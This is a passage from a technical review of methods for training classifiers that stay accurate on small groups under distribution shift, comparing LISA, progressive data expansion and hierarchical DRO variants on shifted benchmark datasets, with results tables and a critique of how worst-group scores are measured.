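Yao and colleagues' own comparisons give blending a little more credit. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the original datasets.

| Training method | CMNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blending random pairs | 3.1% | 56.2% | 46.4% | 67.2% |
| Blending within each group | 24.0% | 68.0% | 58.3% | 69.2% |
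| Upweighting small groups, no blending | 66.0% | 88.0% | 83.3% | 69.2% |
| Upweighting and blending random pairs | 71.8% | 85.6% | 88.0% | 66.1% |
| LISA | 73.3% | 89.2% | 89.3% | 72.6% |

LISA beats upweighting by only 1.2 points on Waterbirds, which fits Teney and colleagues' result. It beats upweighting by 6 points on CelebA, but combining upweighting with random blending closes most of that gap. Most of LISA's benefit on the image datasets seems to come from rebalancing, which has no effect on a subtype that the training set lacks.

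*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) later introduced InterpoLL, which mixes a smaller share of a minority example's representation into that of a majority example with the same label. InterpoLL beat LISA by 3.4 points on MultiNLI's minority examples and by 3.2 points on CivilComments, but like LISA, it still depends on the minority sample.

### What a blend can contain

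Each blend lies between two training examples, so it will not have a property that no training picture has, except by an accident of overlaying. For example, blending two upright sevens gives a blurred upright seven rather than a sideways one.

Mixing can, however, give a group a property from another group's examples. A blond man can be paired with a blond woman who wears glasses because they share a label, and with CutMix the pasted patch may contain her glasses. The result is roughly a blond man with glasses, labelled "blond", which is the kind of example Shifted CelebA removes from training.

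Same-attribute pairs help too. Suppose LISA pastes together pictures of a blond man and a non-blond man with glasses, and the chance that the glasses stay visible equals the share of the blend that comes from their wearer's picture. Blends of men that show glasses would then be labelled 60% "not blond" on average, compared with 100% for unblended pictures of men with glasses, so glasses would be a much weaker clue to hair colour.

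Overlaying whole pictures transfers less. In Shifted Waterbirds, LISA can blend a mallard on land with a gull at sea, which puts a gull in a picture with trees. But LISA blends in the sea behind the gull at the same strength as the gull, and the land in a waterbird blend always comes from a picture of a duck or other waterfowl, so the network is never trained on a gull against land alone.

Yao and colleagues' theory is limited in a similar way. They model each group as a cloud of points and assume that the step from one class's centre to the other's is the same for every attribute. Under further conditions, they prove that LISA has a lower worst-group error than ERM or ordinary mixup when the attribute is strongly linked to the label. A second theorem covers a new attribute value, such as a new hospital, but requires the same step between the classes there. Putting glasses on blond men but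 not on non-blond men changes the step between their centres, so neither theorem applies.

Yao and colleagues also tested LISA on MetaShift's cat and dog pictures, varying the distance between training and test backgrounds. As that distance rose from 0.44 to 1.43 on the benchmark's scale, LISA's worst-group accuracy fell from 81.3% to 37.5%. Its lead over the best alternative grew with distance, as they emphasise, but the lead was only 3.3 points at the largest distance, where every method scored below the 50% expected from random guessing.

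### LISA on the shifted sets

These limits suggest a large drop in accuracy on the digits, because no group contains sideways digits, and a small drop on Waterbirds, where gulls are common in another group. On CelebA, they suggest a somewhat smaller drop than Group DRO's, because of the leaked glasses. Jo and colleagues measured the following worst-group accuracies, with standard deviations over three runs for the shifted sets.

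| Dataset | LISA, original | LISA, shifted | Group DRO, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | 73.3% | 42.9% ± 10.0 | 65.9% ± 8.2 |
| Waterbirds | 89.2% | 79.1% ± 1.8 | 91.7% ± 0.3 |
| CelebA | 89.3% | 60.6% ± 1.1 | 59.8% ± 3.2 |

Only the first prediction clearly holds. The drop on CMNIST is 30 points, which is probably too large to be due to chance, even though the runs vary by 10 points. But the prediction doesn't explain why LISA did so much worse than Group DRO, which also had no sideways digits to learn from. The network may learn coarser shapes from overlaid digits, and these may be harder to recognize after a quarter turn, but nobody has tested this.

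The Waterbirds result contradicts the prediction. LISA lost 10 points, while Group DRO lost 2.4 and DFR-Tr lost one. Part of the reason may be that when LISA blends in an image of a gull, the sea background comes with it. But LISA's average accuracy also rose from 91.8% to 94.2%, which is more consistent with a network that has shifted further towards the large groups than with one that has only been tested on unfamiliar birds. Jo and colleagues took the original scores from Yao and colleagues but ran the shifted experiments with their own implementation, so a difference in tuning could produce this pattern.

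On CelebA, LISA and Group DRO perform equally well. If blending put glasses on blond men, it made no measurable difference. There may have been too few such blends, since glasses are rare among blond women, or a network may learn little about real photographs from a man's face with a rectangle of someone else's pasted over it.

This evidence comes from one study with three runs per dataset, because Shen and colleagues did not test LISA. LISA therefore also remains untested on text with within-group shift. In Shifted CivilComments, it could blend a toxic comment about black people with a toxic comment about white people, producing a toxic representation with traces of both mentions. This might help it do better than methods that only reweight.

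### Progressive data expansion

PDE starts from a small balanced set and adds the rest of the data in stages. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. Draw a group-balanced sample from the training set, as DFR-Tr does. It has 224 images for Waterbirds and 5,548 for CelebA (3.4% of the training set).
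2. Warm up by training the whole network on this set, for 140 passes on Waterbirds and 16 on CelebA.
3. Add a few new examples (10 for Waterbirds, 50 for CelebA), drawn as evenly from the groups as possible. Train for another ten passes over the enlarged set, then add more.
4. Keep the version of the network with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

The reasoning comes from a simplified network in which a real feature of strength β_c competes with a spurious feature of strength β_s. Let α be the share of training examples in which the spurious feature points to the right label. The network learns the spurious feature first if

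β_c³ < β_s³(2α − 1)

With α = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, the network learns the background unless the bird is at least 97% as strong a signal as the background. In a balanced set, α is 0.5, the right-hand side is zero, and the examples push the spurious feature equally in both directions. The network then learns the real feature, and the hope is that it will keep doing so when unbalanced data are added.

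Deng and colleagues attribute this persistence to momentum. Their optimiser moves the parameters by a running average of past gradients, so the direction learned in the warm-up carries over. The evidence for this is mixed. On Waterbirds, accuracy dropped quickly when they cleared the running average after the warm-up. On artificial data, clearing it lowered worst-group accuracy only from 93.0% to 92.5%. Adding all the remaining data at once lowered it to 74.2%, so adding data slowly seems to matter at least as much as momentum.

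### An early model built on the minority sample

PDE starts from weights pretrained on ImageNet and trains every layer on the balanced sample before adding other examples, whereas DFR fits only its last layer to that sample. Most of PDE's accuracy comes from this warm-up stage. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 87.8% after the warm-up and 91.0% at the end of training.

The later stages also add little data. On CelebA, the best network appeared after training on an average of 0.7 times as many images as the full training set contains, counting repeats. The warm-up accounts for 0.55 of that, and the first ten passes over the enlarged subset after an addition would take another 0.34. So the selected network had typically seen only one or two batches of 50 new images, and about 97% of the training set had not been used. The same calculation for Waterbirds gives about 50 added images. Some of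 the improvement after the warm-up probably comes from the smaller training steps that Deng and colleagues use in the later stages.

The warm-up already includes every example from the smallest group, so later stages cannot add more. If those examples are unrepresentative, they remain so throughout training.

Balancing also discards examples in other groups that could have made up for the gap. The full Waterbirds training set has 1,057 waterbirds on water, including many seabirds, but the warm-up set keeps only 56. For Shifted CelebA, the glasses rates assumed earlier imply about 460 blond women with glasses in the full training set and about 30 in the warm-up set. The warm-up set would also contain about 95 non-blond men with glasses but no blond men with glasses, so the cancellation in Deng and colleagues' theory would not extend to glasses.

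### PDE on the shifted sets

The table gives worst-group accuracy, with standard deviations over three runs for the shifted sets.

| Dataset | Original | Shifted (Jo and colleagues) | Shifted (Shen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | 72.6% | 65.3% ± 11.1 | 62.8% ± 7.8 |
| Waterbirds | 90.3% | 84.4% ± 4.6 | – |
| CelebA | 91.0% | 56.3% ± 11.2 | 35.9% ± 3.4 |
| CivilComments | – | – | 39.0% ± 3.9 |

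The CMNIST losses of 7 and 10 points are about the size of the variation between runs. The smallest CMNIST group has about 3,000 images, so the warm-up set is large and PDE's dependence on it should matter less. Shen and colleagues' validation images include sideways digits, but PDE did not score higher in their experiments than in Jo and colleagues'.

PDE lost 6 points on Waterbirds, more than Group DRO did. A larger loss would be expected if PDE discards most of the seabirds, but the result is weak evidence of this because the spread was 4.6 points. On CivilComments, PDE scored 2 points above ERM, which is no measurable benefit.

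On CelebA, PDE had the highest original score of all the methods that Jo and colleagues list, but it scored 35 points lower in their experiments and 55 points lower in Shen and colleagues'. The score in Shen and colleagues' study means that PDE classified about 42 of the 116 blond men with glasses correctly, which is 11 points better than ERM and 23 points worse than Group DRO in the same study.

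It is unclear why the two studies differ by 20 points, since they built the dataset in the same way. Shen and colleagues tried adding 50, 100 and 500 images at a time, and large additions can hurt performance. On the original Waterbirds, Deng and colleagues scored 2 points lower when they added 50 at a time instead of 10. Jo and colleagues' runs also varied by 11 points. The validation set has no blond men in glasses, so step 4 cannot distinguish a network that relies on glasses from one that does not, and which kind it keeps may be largely luck.

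## Hierarchical DRO: allowing for change inside each group

Group DRO, DFR, LISA and PDE all need each group's training sample to represent that group well at test time. Hierarchical DRO relaxes this requirement. Jo and colleagues kept Group DRO's search for the worst mixture of groups and added a search for the worst change inside each group, up to a chosen limit. Their method beat the other four on all three of their shifted datasets. Shen and colleagues later found that a related method made most of the same gains without allowing for change inside groups, which makes it less clear that allowing for such change explains the gains.

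### The ambiguity set

Group DRO's ambiguity set contains every mixture of the training groups. In hierarchical DRO, each group can also move, so the set becomes

{ Σ β_g Q_g : β_g ≥ 0, Σ β_g = 1, and W∞(Q_g, P_g) ≤ ε_g for every group g }

Here P_g is the distribution of the training examples in group g, Q_g is a possible test distribution for the same group, and W∞ is a distance between distributions. The radius ε_g limits how far Q_g can be from P_g. If every radius is zero, each Q_g equals P_g, and the set is the same as Group DRO's.

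The general method also limits how far the proportions β can move from those in training. Jo and colleagues dropped that limit in practice because developers seldom know the test proportions in advance, and because worst-group accuracy corresponds to the most extreme mixture.

### Wasserstein distance

A Wasserstein distance measures how much movement it takes to turn one distribution into another. Each example can be pictured as a grain of sand on a map where similar examples lie close together, so that turning P_g into Q_g means moving grains. W₁, the most common version, is the average distance the grains travel under the plan that makes this average as small as possible. W∞ is the longest distance any grain travels under the plan that makes this distance as short as possible. If both plans leave 99 of 100 grains in place and move one by 10 units, W₁ is 0.1 and W∞ is 10. *Optimal Transport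 for Machine Learners* (2025) contrasts the average displacement in ordinary Wasserstein distances with the worst displacement in W∞.

Jo and colleagues use the network's representation as the map. Distances between raw images measure similarity poorly, since moving a bird slightly to the left changes many pixels but nothing important. They set the distance between two examples with different labels to infinity, so a waterbird can't turn into a landbird.

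Many robust methods use a divergence instead, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same examples. An ambiguity set defined this way contains only new weightings of the training examples, because any example outside the sample must have zero probability. A Wasserstein set also contains distributions that include new points. For example, they can include a blond man with glasses if his representation is close enough to that of a blond man without glasses in the training data.

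However, the ambiguity set can exclude a new group made up entirely of familiar examples. In the collapsed lung example, 80% of the patients had a chest drain. If a hospital applies the classifier only to patients without a drain, each of them may closely resemble someone in the original group. But turning the old group into the new one means moving 80% of the cases from "drain" to "no drain". If those two kinds of image lie further apart than ε_g, the new group is outside the ambiguity set. A small radius therefore covers slightly unfamiliar examples, but not a large change in the mix of familiar ones. GC-DRO reweights examples inside each group, so it covers changes in the mix but not unfamiliar examples.

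### From distributions to nudged examples

No program can search through every distribution in the set. Jo and colleagues get around this in three steps, starting with fixed parameters θ.

First, each group's distribution can shift independently, so one can find the worst Q_g for each group separately and then the worst proportions.

Second, W∞ limits how far each example can move, regardless of how far the others move. In the worst Q_g, every example therefore moves to the point within ε_g where its loss is highest. Jo and colleagues take this result from a 2017 paper by Staib and Jegelka. It makes their method a form of adversarial training, in which a model learns from the most damaging small changes to its inputs. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann survey the connections between DRO and adversarial training in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024).

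Third, the search runs over representation vectors z′ instead of images. Only the last layer lies between such a vector and the loss, so this search is cheap. The objective becomes

min over θ of max over β of Σ β_g L_g(θ)

where L_g(θ) is the average, over the training examples i in group g, of

max of ℓ(z′, yᵢ) over all z′ with ‖z′ − z(xᵢ)‖ ≤ ε_g

and z(xᵢ) is the representation of image xᵢ.

The third step makes this objective an upper bound. Every image within the radius has a representation within the radius, but some vectors within the radius may not represent any image. The maximum over vectors is therefore at least as high as the maximum over images. A low value of the objective guarantees a low loss on the whole ambiguity set, but training may also protect against vectors that no image can produce.

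The training loop then repeats three updates:

1. Nudge each representation by one gradient step in the direction that raises its loss. If the result is outside the radius, pull it back to the edge.
2. Compute the loss at the nudged points and raise the weights of groups with high losses, as in Group DRO.
3. Change the network's parameters to lower the weighted loss at the nudged points.

Jo and colleagues prove that the error shrinks at the same 1/√T rate as in Group DRO, but only for a convex loss and a fixed representation. In practice, the representation changes during training, and so do the distances that define the ambiguity set.

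### What a nudge does to the loss

With two labels and a linear last layer, the worst nudge has an exact formula, which Shen and colleagues derive. Write the label as y = 1 or y = −1 and the classifier's score as w·z + b. The margin m = y(w·z + b) is positive if the prediction is right, and larger if it is more confident. A nudge of length ε does the most damage if it points straight towards the wrong side of the decision boundary, and it then lowers the margin by ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The logistic loss becomes

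log(1 + exp(−(m − ε‖w‖)))

With a weight norm of 2 and a radius of 0.3, a margin of 1 shrinks to 0.4, and the loss rises from 0.31 to 0.51.

For two labels, hierarchical DRO amounts to requiring a larger margin from each group, by an amount ε_g‖w‖. It shifts all examples that share a label in the same direction, regardless of their content, so it does not simulate specific changes such as glasses or gulls. The method resembles Sagawa and colleagues' size adjustment, which adds C/√n_g to a group's loss. The size adjustment adds the same amount for every example, though, while the shift in hierarchical DRO has more effect on examples near the boundary. In the example above, the shift adds 0.20 to the loss at a margin of 1, but only about 0.015 at a margin of 4. Jo and colleagues used both methods and tuned C along with the radius.

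A larger margin can still help with glasses. The hair-colour classifier had the score 3h − 2e − 1, where h stands for blond hair and e for glasses. Blond men without glasses had no direct influence on the weight of e, but with nudges they do. For a radius of 0.3, the worst nudge for a blond man without glasses lowers h from 1 to 0.75 and raises e from 0 to 0.17, which reduces his score from 2 to 0.92. If the weight on glasses were zero, the worst nudge would lower his score only to 1.1.

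Removing the weight on glasses leaves this man's loss at 0.13 without nudges, but lowers it from 0.34 to 0.29 with them. Training with nudges on blond men without glasses therefore pushes the weight on glasses towards zero. Real glasses would lower the score by 2, while the nudge lowers it by only 1.08. The radius would have to be 0.55 to cover glasses fully. The formal guarantee doesn't apply in this example, but training still moves the weights in a useful direction.

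The same pressure acts on every weight, including the one on hair. Jo and colleagues describe the general effect as a penalty. To a first approximation, nudging increases the loss by ε_g times the size of its gradient with respect to the representation.

Shen and colleagues object that a single gradient step approximates the worst nudge poorly. But with two labels, the gradient already points in the right direction, so the only possible error is that the step falls short of the full radius. How much this matters depends on the step size. The exact formula removes the problem for two labels, but with more labels and the usual loss, Shen and colleagues have to use another upper bound.

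### How large the allowance is

Jo and colleagues set each group's radius by its number of training examples, n_g:

ε_g = ε/√n_g

The developer chooses a single number, ε. Each group's radius is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, as sampling error usually is, so a group four times as large has half the radius. In Waterbirds, the radius for the 56 waterbirds on land is 7.9 times the radius for the 3,498 landbirds on land. If the small group's radius is 0.3, the large group's is 0.038.

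The rule suits some of the shifted sets better than others. In Shifted CelebA, the radius for blond men is 7 times that for non-blond women, the largest group. In Shifted CMNIST, the largest radius is only twice the smallest. The red digits with label 1, which appear sideways at test, have almost the same radius as the green digits with label 0, which stay upright. Group size is a reasonable guide to sampling error, but it doesn't indicate which groups will change for other reasons.

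Choosing ε is harder, because the amount of change at test is unknown. Jo and colleagues tried eight values, which gave the smallest group a radius between 0.05 and 0.38. They chose among them by creating artificial shifts within the training data:

1. Arrange the examples of each group along a line with t-SNE, a method that places examples with similar representations near each other.
2. Cut the line into five equal parts.
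3. Hold out the part at one end, train on the other 80%, and measure accuracy on the held-out part. Do the same for the other end.
4. Keep the ε with the best minority-group accuracy over both tests.

On Waterbirds, one end of the line contained mostly long-beaked birds and the other mostly short-beaked ones, so the ordering reflects real differences between birds. The procedure also uses no test data. But a group of 56 images has only about 11 at each end, so one image changes the measured accuracy by 9 points. In Shifted CelebA, each end has about 290 blond men, none of them with glasses, so the chosen ε may suit differences in pose or lighting better than glasses.

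The radius also has no fixed scale. If training doubled every feature in the representation and halved the weights of the last layer, the predictions would stay the same, but a radius of 0.3 would lower the margins by only half as much. The penalty on large parameters discourages some of this rescaling but doesn't rule it out. It is therefore hard to say whether a radius of 0.3 is large or small, or to compare radii between networks.

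### Scores on the shifted sets

The table shows worst-group accuracy for hierarchical DRO, with its lead over Group DRO in the same study in brackets. The original Waterbirds score uses corrected labels.

| Dataset | Original | Shifted (Jo and colleagues) | Shifted (Shen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | 73.6% | 71.8% (+5.9) | 72.7% (+1.4) |
| Waterbirds | 95.1% | 93.7% (+2.0) | – |
| CelebA | 90.4% | 72.1% (+12.3) | 72.4% (+13.2) |
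| CivilComments | – | – | 40.8% (+6.0) |

The benefit is clearest on CelebA, where the two studies report very similar results. Hierarchical DRO classified about 84 of the 116 blond men with glasses correctly, compared with about 69 for Group DRO. Its score was still 18 points lower than on the original dataset, but Group DRO's fell by about 30. Allowing for change inside groups therefore removed a little over a third of the drop, and it lowered average accuracy by about one point.

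The other datasets left less room for improvement or gave less certain results. On the digits, both methods come fairly close to the ceiling of about 75% set by the wrong labels. On Waterbirds, Group DRO had lost little to begin with. On CivilComments, the 6-point lead is no larger than the variation between Group DRO's runs, and DFR-Tr scored the same 40.8%.

Jo and colleagues also compared heat maps of the image regions that influenced predictions on Waterbirds. Group DRO's maps often highlighted one narrow area near the bird's torso or in the background, while hierarchical DRO's covered the wings, beak and feet. This fits the formula, because a penalty on ‖w‖ favours many moderate weights over a few large ones. The images were again ones that Group DRO got wrong and hierarchical DRO got right, so they illustrate the idea more than they test it.

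### One ball for the whole training set

Allowing for distribution shift achieves little if the method ignores groups. Jo and colleagues tested standard Wasserstein DRO, which lets the whole training distribution shift within a single radius, regardless of group. They used the same distance and training settings as for hierarchical DRO and tried a wide range of radii. At every radius, worst-group accuracy was well below hierarchical DRO's on both Shifted Waterbirds and Shifted CelebA.

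They give two reasons. A single ball does not allow for a rare group becoming common, and a single radius cannot be larger for groups with few examples. The first is probably more important. Without group weights, the nudged loss is still an average in which the 56 waterbirds on land count for 1.2%. Requiring a larger margin on every picture does not stop the network from using the background, which gives the right answer for 95% of the pictures.

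### Moving the inputs instead of the representation

Konti and colleagues developed a closely related method and tested it on census data. They also surround each group with a Wasserstein ball, but they use W₁ and move the inputs themselves. Since W₁ limits only the average distance moved, a few examples can move far if the others don't move.

A shared budget is awkward to enforce for a neural network, so Konti and colleagues replace the radius with a price, γ. For each training example, the program looks for a new point that maximises

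loss at the new point − γ × distance moved

It takes 100 gradient steps towards such a point, then updates the group weights and the network much as hierarchical DRO does. If γ is very large, nothing moves and the method becomes Group DRO. If γ is close to zero, there is almost no penalty for moving.

The first test used training data with equal shares of each education level in the Adult data, and test data with the natural mix. The figures are averages over ten runs, with standard deviations for the worst group.

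| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average of the six groups | Gap between best and worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 8% ± 2 | 55% | 92 points |
| Single Wasserstein ball | 3% ± 1 | 52% | 97 points |
| Group DRO | 56% ± 4 | 70% | 26 points |
| Konti and colleagues' method | 61% ± 6 | 71% | 19 points |

Almost all of the improvement over ERM comes from Group DRO's weights. Allowing for change inside each group adds 5 points, less than the standard deviation of the method's score. The single ball did worse than ERM, which supports Jo and colleagues' finding on images.

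In the second test, the share of people above an education cutoff ranged from 10% to 90%. The new method's worst-group accuracy stayed between 60% and 63%, and Group DRO's was between 40% and 45%. This looks like a much stronger result, but each method's score, including ERM's, hardly changed across these mixes. The shift inside the groups therefore seems to do little harm here, and the 15- to 20-point lead must come mostly from something else. Group DRO had also scored 56% on the natural mix, which presumably lies between the two extremes, yet it never got near that score on any of the artificial mixes. Some other difference between the two experiments probably affected its score.

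The results for γ raise a similar doubt. The best value was 0.0001, at which the penalty for moving an example by 10 units is only 0.001 in loss, so the number and size of the gradient steps must have limited the moves more than the penalty did. Worst-group accuracy stayed above 58% for every γ from 0.0001 to 8. Konti and colleagues see this as a practical advantage, since users don't need to tune γ carefully. But a high enough γ should reproduce Group DRO's accuracy of 56%. Either 8 is not high enough, or the moves contribute only a small part of the gain.

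Both methods set the size of the allowance by a fixed rule, which is an obvious weakness. Jung, Lee and colleagues point out in *Per-Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Per-GDRO) with Learnable Ambiguity Set Sizes* that a policy change or a new environment may affect some groups more than others. Like both methods, Per-GDRO uses a Wasserstein set inside each group, but it also uses a divergence to limit how far the group weights can move. An automatic, gradient-free search chooses the sizes of these sets.

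### Learning the radii from validation data

Shen and colleagues treat the radii as something to learn. Their method, Bi-HDRO, has two levels:

- The lower level fits the last layer to the training data by hierarchical DRO, with the representation and the radii held fixed.
- The upper level adjusts the representation, the radii and a parameter η to lower the worst-group loss on the validation data, without nudges. A large η keeps the group weights in the lower level nearly equal.

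The lower level is convex because it involves only a linear classifier. *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced this division of the network and the program that solves the two levels together. Refitting the last layer completely after each change to the representation would take too long, so the program instead adds a penalty that grows with the distance between the current lower-level solution and the best one.

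The table shows worst-group accuracy on the shifted sets, with standard deviations over three runs. The second row is Bi-HDRO with every radius fixed at zero.

| Method | CMNIST | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical DRO | 72.7% ± 0.2 | 72.4% ± 3.0 | 40.8% ± 3.1 |
| Two-level training, no nudges | 73.9% ± 0.9 | 77.0% ± 4.3 | 57.9% ± 5.1 |
| Grid search for ε | 72.3% ± 2.1 | 82.5% ± 2.0 | 54.7% ± 2.3 |
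| Grid search for ε and η | 73.7% ± 0.7 | 82.1% ± 2.5 | 57.9% ± 6.5 |
| Bi-HDRO, one learned ε | 74.0% ± 0.3 | 81.8% ± 3.5 | 59.5% ± 3.5 |
| Bi-HDRO, learned radius for each group | 74.2% ± 0.3 | 82.8% ± 3.1 | 57.4% ± 2.0 |

Bi-HDRO scored 82.8% on the shifted CelebA set, equivalent to classifying 96 of the 116 blond men with glasses correctly. This is the highest score on that set in either study. But a separate radius for each group did no better than a single learned ε, and learning ε did about as well as choosing it by grid search, so its main advantage is convenience.

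One run of Bi-HDRO took 2 minutes on CelebA, compared with 52 for hierarchical DRO, but it took longer on the digits (111 minutes, compared with 7) and the comments (65, compared with 10). However, hierarchical DRO needed a search over 16 settings. If each setting took as long as the reported run, Bi-HDRO took less time overall on CelebA and the comments, and about the same time on the digits.

Shen and colleagues also prove a bound on the worst-group loss of a classifier tuned this way. The bound tightens as the smallest training and validation groups grow. It applies only to new examples from the distribution that produced the data, so it does not cover a group that changes afterwards.

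### Where the gain comes from

Bi-HDRO keeps most of its advantage over Group DRO without nudges. On CelebA, two-level training without nudges scored 18 points above Group DRO and about 5 points above hierarchical DRO. Adding learned radii raised the score by another 6 points, a difference of about seven pictures. On CivilComments, two-level training without nudges scored 23 points above Group DRO, and adding the radii produced no measurable gain.

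One likely reason is that Shen and colleagues train the representation on the validation labels. The competing methods that use group labels in training use validation data only to choose settings or stopping points. Bi-HDRO therefore trains on sideways digits, and probably on toxic comments that mention both black and white people, although the training sets contain neither. Its 23-point lead on CivilComments is less impressive if the competing method could not learn from such comments.

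A fairer comparison would train Group DRO on the training and validation sets together, or include the version of DFR that fits its last layer to validation data. Shen and colleagues left that version out for fairness, but Bi-HDRO also learns from the validation groups. They also choose the final network by its validation accuracy, which is not an independent check because the representation was trained on the same examples.

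Validation data can't explain the CelebA result in the same way, because the validation set has no blond men with glasses. Two other explanations seem plausible. Fitting the last layer to one set of images and adjusting the representation on another discourages features that fit only the training images. DFR-Tr seemed to benefit from a similar split. The short training time may also matter. After two minutes, the network is probably still close to its pretrained weights and has had little time to learn that men with glasses are never blond. Running Group DRO with the same split and an equally short schedule would help separate these effects from that of the nudges.

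Shen and colleagues' second method, Bi-PG-DRO, gives more evidence that the nudges are not essential. It is for training sets without group labels, and extends Ghosal and Li's method, which replaces definite groups with probabilities. The network that predicts these probabilities becomes part of the upper level, so it learns whatever grouping lowers worst-group loss on the validation data. An extra term keeps the predicted group sizes close to the known proportions. The groupings don't have to be accurate. Without the extra term, the network predicted the attribute poorly, but worst-group validation accuracy was affected much less.

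| Method | Shifted CMNIST | Shifted CelebA | Shifted CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG-DRO | 64.3% | 66.7% | 16.1% |
| Two-level training, η fixed | 67.8% | 69.8% | 66.2% |
| The same, with the extra term | 71.0% | 73.3% | 68.0% |
| Bi-PG-DRO (also learns η) | 71.7% | 76.7% | 68.2% |

Bi-PG-DRO doesn't allow for change inside groups, yet it scores higher on CelebA than hierarchical DRO with true group labels, and higher on CivilComments than every version of Bi-HDRO. Shen and colleagues found that adding nudges made validation performance worse on all three datasets. When the method learned the radii on the digits, they all ended at zero, whether they started at zero or at 0.38.

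A radius can grow only if nudging the training examples lowers the loss on the validation set. That alone would make small radii likely on CelebA, because its validation set does not contain the change that the nudges should protect against. This explanation does not apply to the digits, where the validation images in the changed group are sideways and the radii still fell to zero. Perhaps the representation had already learned to handle sideways digits from the validation images, so nudges could not lower the loss further. Uncertain group membership may also make nudges less useful. In either case, learned radii measure what helps on the validation set and are a poor guide to changes that have yet to happen.

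### Can a nudge stand for a new species?

The largest radius that Jo and colleagues tried for the smallest group was 0.38. A ResNet-50 representation has 2,048 features, so a shift of that length, spread evenly, changes each feature by about 0.008. Two photographs of different birds almost certainly differ by more than that. Because W∞ limits how far every point can move, the test distribution is outside the ambiguity set if even a few of the test seabirds lie further than ε_g from every duck or other waterfowl in the training group. The formal guarantee therefore seems unlikely to cover any of the shifted sets.

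However, the guarantee is stronger than good performance requires. With two labels, only movement towards the decision boundary lowers the margin. A gull's representation may be far from a mallard's, but if most of the difference runs parallel to the boundary, the classifier labels both as waterbirds with similar confidence. A shift of 0.38 directly towards the boundary could then lower the margin more than the whole change of species. One could test this by comparing the drop in margin between a group's training and test examples with ε_g‖w‖, the drop that the method is designed to withstand.

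The scores fit this explanation fairly well. On Waterbirds, the new species barely reduce accuracy even for Group DRO. On CelebA, hair colour is still visible and competes with a misleading clue, so a larger margin corrects some of the borderline cases. The 28% of blond men with glasses who are still misclassified presumably lie too far on the wrong side of the decision boundary. On CivilComments, where the misleading clue is probably stronger, most of the changed group stays misclassified. Nudges also can't add features that the representation lacks, so for sideways digits they can at best make the network rely more evenly on the features it already has.

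## How robustness is measured and how firm the scores are

Under within-group shift, the scores of robust training methods often differ by 5 to 15 points. A small test group, wrong labels or a lucky choice of network can produce differences of that size. A reliable test compares the same method's scores with and without the shift, using correctly labelled examples and a test group large enough to keep chance variation small. The developer should also choose the network without having seen the shift. Most published experiments fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

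### Why the average hides the failure

In Jo and colleagues' average, each group counts in proportion to its share of the training set, and blond men make up only about 0.9% of the CelebA training images. If accuracy on them falls by 30 points and nothing else changes, the average falls by

0.009 × 30 ≈ 0.3 points

The table applies this calculation to Jo and colleagues' original and shifted CelebA scores. All figures are percentage points.

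| Method | Fall in worst-group accuracy | Fall in average this would cause | Reported fall in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 29.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| LISA | 28.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| PDE | 34.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| DFR-Tr | 30.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Hierarchical DRO | 18.3 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

For the first four methods, the change in the score on blond men accounts for the whole change in the average, within the variation between runs. Hierarchical DRO had the smallest fall on blond men but the largest fall in the average, so it must have lost about a point on the other groups.

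Methods can rank in the opposite order on average accuracy and worst-group accuracy. In Shen and colleagues' CelebA experiments, ERM tied for the highest average accuracy, 95.4%, but scored 25.0% on its worst group. Bi-HDRO averaged 90.1% and scored 82.8% on its worst group.

On the coloured digits, the average does reveal the failure. Jo and colleagues must have weighted their averages by the test proportions, in which red digits with label 1 count for 45%, because ERM averages only 12.9% on the original version. At the training proportions, a network that classifies by colour would average about 80%.

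An equal-weight average of the group accuracies is a compromise between overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy. Konti and colleagues report this average, and Yang and colleagues include a similar measure, the accuracy on a group-balanced dataset. With four groups, a 30-point fall in one group's accuracy lowers either measure by 7.5 points.

A classifier can have high worst-group accuracy but low precision, which is the share of its predictions of a class, such as "blond", that are right. Yang and colleagues found that on several datasets, worst-group accuracy rises as worst-case precision falls. Suppose a classifier for Shifted CelebA has a worst-group accuracy of 83%, on the 116 blond men in the test set, and is right on 90% of the 7,535 non-blond men. It then calls about 96 blond men and 750 non-blond men "blond", so only about 11% of the men it calls blond are blond.

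### Sampling error on 116 photographs

A different set of 116 blond men with glasses would give a somewhat different score, even for the same network. If the network's true accuracy on such men is p, the standard error of its measured accuracy on n photographs is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 60% on 116 examples has a standard error of 4.5 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the score is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 51% to 69%.

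Hierarchical DRO scored 72.1% on this set and Group DRO 59.8%. If the two scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of √(4.2² + 4.6²) ≈ 6.2 points, so the gap of 12.3 points is about two standard errors. A gap at least this large would happen by chance about one time in twenty if the methods were equally good, which only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. This is the largest gain over Group DRO that Jo and colleagues report.

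The published standard deviations make the result look much firmer than it is, because they leave out the error that comes from having so few photographs. All three runs use the same 116 photographs and differ only in the random choices made during training, so if the photographs happen to suit one method, they suit it in every run. The standard deviations over these runs were 2.0 points for hierarchical DRO and 3.2 for Group DRO. Based on these alone, the difference between the two averages is more than five times its standard error of 2.2 points.

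Which kind of error matters more depends on the dataset. The table assumes that the changed group is the worst one. The CelebA and CMNIST scores are from Jo and colleagues, and the CivilComments score is from Shen and colleagues.

| Shifted set | Test examples in the changed group | Group DRO's score | Standard error from sampling | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 116 | 59.8% | 4.6 | 3.2 |
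| CMNIST | 8,953 | 65.9% | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| CivilComments | 1,910 | 34.8% | 1.1 | 6.0 |

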